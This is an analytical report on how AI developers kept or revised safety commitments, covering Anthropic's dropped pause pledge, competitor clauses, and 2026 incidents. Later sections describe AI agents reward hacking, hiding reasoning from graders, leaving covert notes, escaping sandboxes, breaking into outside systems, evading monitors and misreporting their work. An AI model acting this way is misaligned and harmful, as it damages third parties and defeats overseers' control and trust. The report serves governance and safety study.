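The companies did best on making AI-generated sound and images identifiable, with an average score of 92.2 percent. But half of them made no models that generate sound or images and received their scores by default. The eight that did averaged 83.9 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, apparently because they gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. Either way,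 at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the scores don't show that the companies broke nearly half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it guards its weights. On the other hand, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

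The wording also made the promises hard to break. The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than any released by then, so a company that never built such a model had almost no obligations. Nobody defined what "protecting children" required. Some companies just declared that they had complied. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

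An average also mixes easy promises with hard ones, the problem Downs and colleagues illustrated with their orchestras. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for giving the government information they did not also make public. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop building anything, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a company would keep a promise to stop.

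### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers promises to stop. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Their evidence ran up to June 3, 2026, before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

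The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic still refused to allow uses for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

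The companies with lower grades had promised much less, so these findings make them look better at keeping promises than the companies with the best grades. A regulator who counted only withdrawn promises would therefore reward companies for never making any. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, so they had no pause pledge to withdraw. Of the five companies that had published one, four retreated. The fifth, xAI, had set danger thresholds but had no procedure linking them to its decisions about releasing models.

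The Future of Life Institute's own view of what developers ought to do affects the grades. For example, one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The panel's members also chose their own weights for the indicators. But readers can see the retreat from pause pledges in the companies' published policies, without relying on the grades. The most discussed case is Anthropic's.

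### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework of this kind. The policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

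PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

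The promise had two weak points from early on. Anthropic's board could amend the policy, and from October 2024 an escape clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent precautions. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and make the case to the US government for regulation.

In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted to breaking the first version of the policy in small ways. It said it had finished one round of tests three days late, run other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous. It then rewrote the rules and, among other changes, extended the interval between tests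 from three months to six.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That same month it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that only a few employees might be capable of stealing a model, and that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address came mostly from other sources. This reasoning may well be right, but the change is a smaller example of a developer revising a requirement at about the time it begins to apply.

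### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

What a developer recommends for the whole industry can differ greatly from what it promises to do itself. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model that could automate most AI research make a strong argument that government-backed hackers could not steal it and that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. For AI this advanced, Anthropic itself promises ambitious research into security, comprehensive records of how it develops its models, systematic checks on the models' behavior and published reports on all of this. It writes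 that it cannot guarantee by itself how safe such AI will be.

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to replace the old promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals and grades its own progress, but it stresses that the goals are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it is going ahead with them. If its main reason is that other companies' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

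An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model because of what it knows about its competitors. It covers the case where Anthropic has, or is about to build, a highly capable model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
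| Strong evidence that all those who have one, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Nothing about delay |

The last row follows from the other two but is not in the appendix. Anthropic adds that it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better precaution if it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying anything. The developer from the earlier example, which reaches a danger threshold with a careless rival six weeks behind, would be in the last row.

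Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, but the two conditions for a compulsory delay stayed the same. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the appendix does not require it to. This promise is very hard to break because it commits the company only to considering a pause.

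### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that making commitments alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

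This is plausible, but it depends on how rivals would react. In Gan's model of the race, when one developer slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, instead expects some companies close behind the leaders to treat a pause as an opportunity. He thinks Anthropic would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. Nobody has tested either prediction. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

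The company also argues that it could not have met some of the requirements alone. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers. The RAND researchers had concluded that this was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the thresholds that called for such protection. He saw no way to be ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

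Another argument is that if admitting a model has crossed a line would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky believed the old policy would have kept Anthropic constantly arguing that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough, which would have distorted its assessments. He would rather the company described the danger accurately without triggering an automatic penalty.

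The thresholds were vague enough to make this a real concern. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an early threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence.

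Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best when it set a difficult but achievable target. It led Anthropic to develop much stronger defenses against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards, because many teams with other priorities could see that the company had to meet the standard. He says voluntary pauses were never one of his main goals for these policies. He thinks no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, so Anthropic did little harm by admitting this.

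### The case against

Many people had believed that Anthropic would pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing beforehand that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it still "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon." He thinks this makes it harder for outsiders to trust Anthropic and for AI companies and governments to make agreements with one another. He also thinks the company should face some consequences for going back on its promise, even if making it was a mistake.

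People relied partly on informal assurances. One critic recalls Anthropic employees explaining, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens when he heard them sing. The employees had acknowledged that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, but according to the critic, none had suggested that it would keep the promise only if other companies made similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a member of Anthropic's board later used the same image to describe what the company was giving up.

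Karnofsky replied that some of this was probably true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. Critics had also quoted an Anthropic researcher's earlier defense of the policy. The researcher responded that the defense had addressed a complaint that the policy did not state when the company would pause. The researcher wrote that the policy did state this, and that whether Anthropic might later change the conditions was a separate question. The researcher had always said that these policies would reduce risk mainly if governments turned them into law, and now thought governments were extremely unlikely to do so.

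These are recollections of private conversations, mostly from people who feel let down, so it is hard to know how typical they are. An employee also can't usually commit a company to keeping a policy that its board is free to amend. How far to rely on such an assurance depends on whether the employee has authority to give it and why the company, if it means it, left it out of the published policy.

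Anthropic nevertheless benefited from being believed. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people the company has hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He doesn't say how many had the pause promise in mind. Someone who joined in 2024 because of that promise cannot get back the two years they spent improving the company's models. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, since Anthropic benefited from the promise before it faced the burden of keeping it.

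Critics also argued that a company that can withdraw a promise whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. In their view, the old policy's apparently clear conditions for a pause left out the requirement that Anthropic's leaders still think pausing was a good idea at the time. The leaders could change the policy if they disagreed with it, so the promise added little to what they would have done anyway. The policy had therefore given little assurance since 2023, they thought, and the change in February only revealed this.

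That is slightly overstated. According to Karnofsky, the policy did change what Anthropic did about jailbreaks. The company also had to defend the withdrawal in public, which is a penalty. But these effects come from embarrassment, which evidently was not enough to make Anthropic keep the most demanding part of the promise.

Critics also objected to the idea of a careful company falling behind careless ones, because whether a company is careful depends on what it does. If a careful developer drops its precautions to keep up with a careless one, it soon differs little from its rival. Karnofsky can reply that Anthropic still publishes more about its risks and does more to reduce them than some of its rivals, and the safety index supports this. He has an interest in the outcome, since he works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. But he agrees with the critics that the public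 can't leave these decisions to AI companies.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives no overall verdict on the update because its effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI's researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. They value the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. They also worry that other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

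### Has the new policy worked as intended?

The record since February is short and somewhat mixed. Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals, one of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, a system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined, and it finished in October 2026. The goal required real research, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. But the company chooses goals it believes it can reach, so meeting them is little evidence of whether it would accept a sacrifice as large as a pause.

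Karnofsky's argument about honesty has had a better test. Anthropic's threshold for highly capable models now concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

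Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It made the announcement in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and based the decision on the models it expected to build (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain.

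The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will admit more when the consequences of admitting it are milder. Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay after reaching the threshold only if it also has the evidence about its competitors that the appendix requires. But if METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic was still slower than an outside evaluator to recognize a warning sign, even though recognizing it would no longer trigger an automatic pause.

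Anthropic has also delayed training without having promised to. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. It would use the time to improve the protection of its model weights and its standards for model behavior, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied. It also moved dozens of employees from building models to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei described the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year.

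*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays pretraining can continue to improve and sell the models it already has. On either description, the delay is some evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again slow down for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a long pause. Amodei still considers pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable."

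Amodei made a similar case for the company's record in an exchange with the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had criticized it for abandoning its pause commitment, among other things. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, recounts that Amodei listed choices that had lost the company money or favor, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, and they suggest that Anthropic will give up something for safety. But most of them were decisions about customers and products. By Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's reasoning, an earlier pause in development would be better evidence of whether the company would pause again.

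### Competitor clauses at other developers

Other leading developers also take their rivals into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. OpenAI has since decided to revise the framework, so the clause may change.

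OpenAI's clause still requires safeguards when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, whereas Anthropic's appendix lets Anthropic go ahead in that case. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only once it has established that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or are being careful. Developers keep most of their work secret, so their rivals will often not know what they are doing.

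The two companies also rely on different events. Outsiders could check OpenAI's claim that it had grounds to relax its safeguards, because they can see when a rival releases a model. Anthropic has to judge which competitors will soon develop a highly capable model, and it may only be able to guess. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgment.

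Google DeepMind stated a more general condition. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not specify which developers or how many. The Future of Life Institute urges the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear whether anyone below its top executives could halt a release.

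Meta's threshold for stopping development includes a comparison with rivals. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the highest level of risk, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes. If a competitor has already released a model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent, Meta can build one with the same ability and argue that it does not uniquely enable anything. Meta would not have to invoke an exception or announce that it was relaxing a rule.

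xAI has less need of such a clause. According to the safety index, nothing in its procedures ties a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so it can go ahead without having to point to a competitor at all.

These clauses can also trigger one another. If xAI released a dangerous model, OpenAI could relax its safeguards somewhat, and Meta could argue that its own similar model was no longer unique. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival would slow this process but not prevent it from starting. The least careful developer would in effect set the minimum safety standard for everyone else, and Anthropic gave that outcome as its reason for not pausing alone.

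### Breaking a promise, revising it and reserving the right to revise it

A developer breaks a promise when it does something the promise forbids while the promise is in force. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it finished its tests three days late. Clear cases are rare, partly because the wording is often ambiguous, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI violated its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

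Anthropic revised its promise openly with version 3.0 of its policy, announcing that different rules would apply from then on. No one has shown that it had trained a model that the old policy required it to hold back. Those who accuse it of breaking its word mean that it had promised to remain bound by the old policy. It is hard to tell whether it had, because the company described its policy both as a public commitment and as a living document that it would keep changing.

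A developer reserves the right to revise a promise by saying at the outset that it may change or suspend the promise. OpenAI's clause reserves this right for one situation and attaches conditions. A general right to amend, like the one Anthropic's board holds, covers every situation and has hardly any conditions. Using either kind of right doesn't break the promise, but the promise was weaker from the start than a quick reader might have thought.

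For someone who relied on the promise, a withdrawal can do as much harm as a breach. A legislator who dropped a bill in 2024 because the leading developers had all promised to pause at dangerous thresholds would have neither the bill nor the promises by 2026, even if every company had followed its own rules for amending its promise. An open withdrawal is still better than a secret breach, because the legislator finds out and can reintroduce the bill.

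The usefulness of publishing policy changes depends on how much warning the developer gives. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and it published version 3.0 on that day. If it had promised a year's notice of any change that weakened the policy, its employees and the legislator would have had time to respond. The company would also have had to decide whether to give up the pause at least a year before the change took effect, without knowing how close its rivals would be by then.

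## Have AI developers repeated failures they set out to prevent?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set out to prevent a particular kind of failure and later reported a similar one. Whether these failures count as repetitions depends largely on when they happened. Several of those discovered in 2026 had happened before the company made its changes, so they were not repetitions. Others happened afterward, but in a different way or with less harm.

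### Training on the chain of thought

Developers read a model's chain of thought to learn what it is trying to do, but this works only if the model has no reason to hide anything there. Reinforcement learning can create such a reason. A grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt at a task. If the grader can see the chain of thought, it may deduct points when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then score better by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it, and training strengthens whichever it does. OpenAI has shown that models can learn to omit incriminating thoughts in this way.

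Both companies therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from their graders. Anthropic's graders saw some of Claude Opus 4's chain of thought, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. Anthropic did want to prevent it by the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but a technical error had exposed the chain of thought in fewer than one in 10,000 training episodes, mostly near the end of training. In April, Anthropic reported that another error had exposed it in about 8 percent of the episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems.

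Anthropic failed to stop a large leak that already existed when it disclosed a smaller one, but it did not fix the problem and then repeat it. The larger leak was at least 800 times the size of the smaller one, and it had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it predated the disclosure. For those two models, Anthropic discovered the error late. Mythos Preview is a worse case because Anthropic was still training it in February, around the time of the disclosure, when the company knew its systems could leak but had not yet found the larger leak.

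Anthropic was watching the same training run closely for other problems. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the smaller error. It estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that one person could have built a reasonably reliable system for catching such errors in a couple of weeks. A reviewer told to look for such errors, reading 100 random examples of what the graders saw, would probably have caught the one affecting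 8 percent of episodes but not the smaller one. Another check is to alter only the chain of thought and see whether the score changes. Redwood speculated that the lapse occurred because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

It is unclear how much harm the larger error did. One reader objected that a grader checking a spreadsheet has no reason to consider the model's reasoning, so the exposure should not have affected the score. Another replied that graders often also apply general standards of conduct, and would mark down a model that said it was cheating. A Redwood researcher guessed that Claude models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mainly for other reasons.

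Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors openly enough for outsiders to criticize them. Redwood didn't consider the errors typical of the company's safety work, since Anthropic was not relying much on the chain of thought when it argued that its models were safe. Redwood was more worried that a similar lapse in the future could leave a developer wrongly confident that a much more dangerous model was safe.

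During its month-long freeze in April, Anthropic made every training environment conform to an agreed specification, added technical barriers against accidental exposure and required staff to recertify each repaired environment. In its August account, Anthropic mentioned no further exposure but admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about other defects as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

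When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem. OpenAI then built an automated system to check, and discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, even though OpenAI also had a policy against this. The problem had gone undetected partly because nobody had yet checked for it with the right tool. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

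### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's larger failure began when it tested the hacking ability of several models with their safeguards reduced. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. In July 2026, agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) got stuck on these and began looking for answers outside the test. They left notes for one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes were from the unsolved group. It also reports that an earlier training run for the main model involved had reinforced cheating, which became more common during that run.

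OpenAI had already tried to fix part of this problem. An agent left the first such note in May, and later that month an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the internal team had seen in May. Within days the agents found new ways to communicate and get online, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed.

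This repeated a failure that OpenAI had only partly recognized. The company had monitors that could read the chain of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold. It also stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case. OpenAI says the pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, came closest to promising non-repetition, though in the terms of Article 30 she promised only prevention. She told reporters that everything OpenAI was doing was "intended to prevent something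 like Hugging Face from happening again," according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

The company's August 26 report was more specific. OpenAI said it would monitor the chain of thought whenever it gave tools, in training or testing, to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time of the break-in. It would train models to stop safely or ask for help when a task was impossible. It also promised clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve restarting it, but it did not name any of those people.

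METR and Redwood published their own analysis of the break-in the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so they were not reviewing how the company had handled the warnings in May.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was not involved in the break-in, but it raised the separate question of whether OpenAI had to stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level needs them during development, while a model at the lower High level needs them only before release.

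On August 7, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking. It then paused much of its work on the model but continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

A critic could argue that the framework called for a complete halt on August 7, because OpenAI spent the next few weeks building safeguards it was already supposed to have. OpenAI could reply that the riskiest work stopped and that the controls on the rest were good enough. Whether it complied depends on how much risk remained during those weeks, which OpenAI judged itself.

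OpenAI's hold on its largest training run ended sooner than its announcements might have suggested. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* noted on August 18 that OpenAI had given no timetable for resuming the work. On August 26 OpenAI wrote that the run was still on hold, and on August 28 it restarted what appears to be the same run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had by then put new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment.

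OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and it published some. It planted tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and Mowshowitz considers Astra highly aware of when it is being tested.

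### Older incidents and a new escape

In September the public learned of several more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year to exchange messages, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. The Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, found signs of activity before and after the period in its original report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in the day after its investigators made the connection, but it told eSecurity Planet, in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, that it had treated the wiki case differently, as an example of misbehavior similar to what it had already disclosed. It acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

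On June 18, an agent had also got around blocks on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the agency responsible until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached some nonpublic files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

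The Australian break-in happened before the one at Hugging Face, so it can't show whether OpenAI's later changes worked. The delay in telling the agency is more relevant, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in in August, while it was promising to handle incidents better. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to the Australian prime minister that its procedures had not been good enough.

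OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had also acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. That timing is too vague to show whether this happened before or after the August changes. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

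OpenAI clearly repeated a failure on September 20, when a model it was training reached the internet without permission. It had tightened its network controls in August to prevent this. The model was being trained on search tasks using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Unlike the earlier incident, this one did not include an attack on another company.

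OpenAI responded to the alert more slowly than its promises would suggest. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm covered only the most serious alerts, and this may not have been one. Still, staff were unsure whether they should stop the run, even though OpenAI had promised clearer rules on stopping runs less than a month earlier.

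### What OpenAI required before it resumed

OpenAI abandoned the model involved, even though its scoring system had correctly penalized the escape. It also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out more attacks on its own defenses. These conditions were an improvement on August, when it had said only that it wanted more evidence of good behavior, because an outsider with access could check whether OpenAI had met them.

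To meet the second condition, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a fairly modest standard, since it allows for a route that is hard to exploit or easy to notice.

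The 11 days appear to be counted from the escape. OpenAI stopped that run first and decided to halt the others later. Condon dates that decision to September 25, which would make the wider pause about six days long.

According to the available accounts, which do not identify who approved the restart, OpenAI alone decided that it had met its conditions. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood had not verified these fixes, and that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organizations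 of unauthorized activity by its agents.

### One release cancelled and another made

On September 28, three days after the wider pause began, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In testing, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done. It had also gone beyond what testers had authorized without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that is too careful about its limits may give up as soon as a task becomes difficult.

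OpenAI must have been reluctant to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release the day before its own developer conference, and nothing it had published clearly required it to. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company kept the base model, the expensive product of pretraining, for later versions. OpenAI gave up one round of further training and some weeks of sales.

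OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later and published the model's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behavior. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

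Leaving out obstacles is a milder form of the dishonesty that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The quoted comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on the cancelled model. Jain also hadn't said what score would meet the bar, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models or lowered it slightly for the second. Mowshowitz suspects that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

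### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face, and it reported three on July 30. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

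In early April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met their goals. Anthropic later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all," where all of the break-ins occurred.

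Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same behavior in earlier models, so the break-ins can fairly be called a more serious version of a known problem. They didn't repeat an earlier break-in that Anthropic had promised to prevent, because it did not yet know of one. It did not discover the January incident until August.

Anthropic's first explanation, that the models had believed they were in a simulation, relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. The company then tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize the systems as real.

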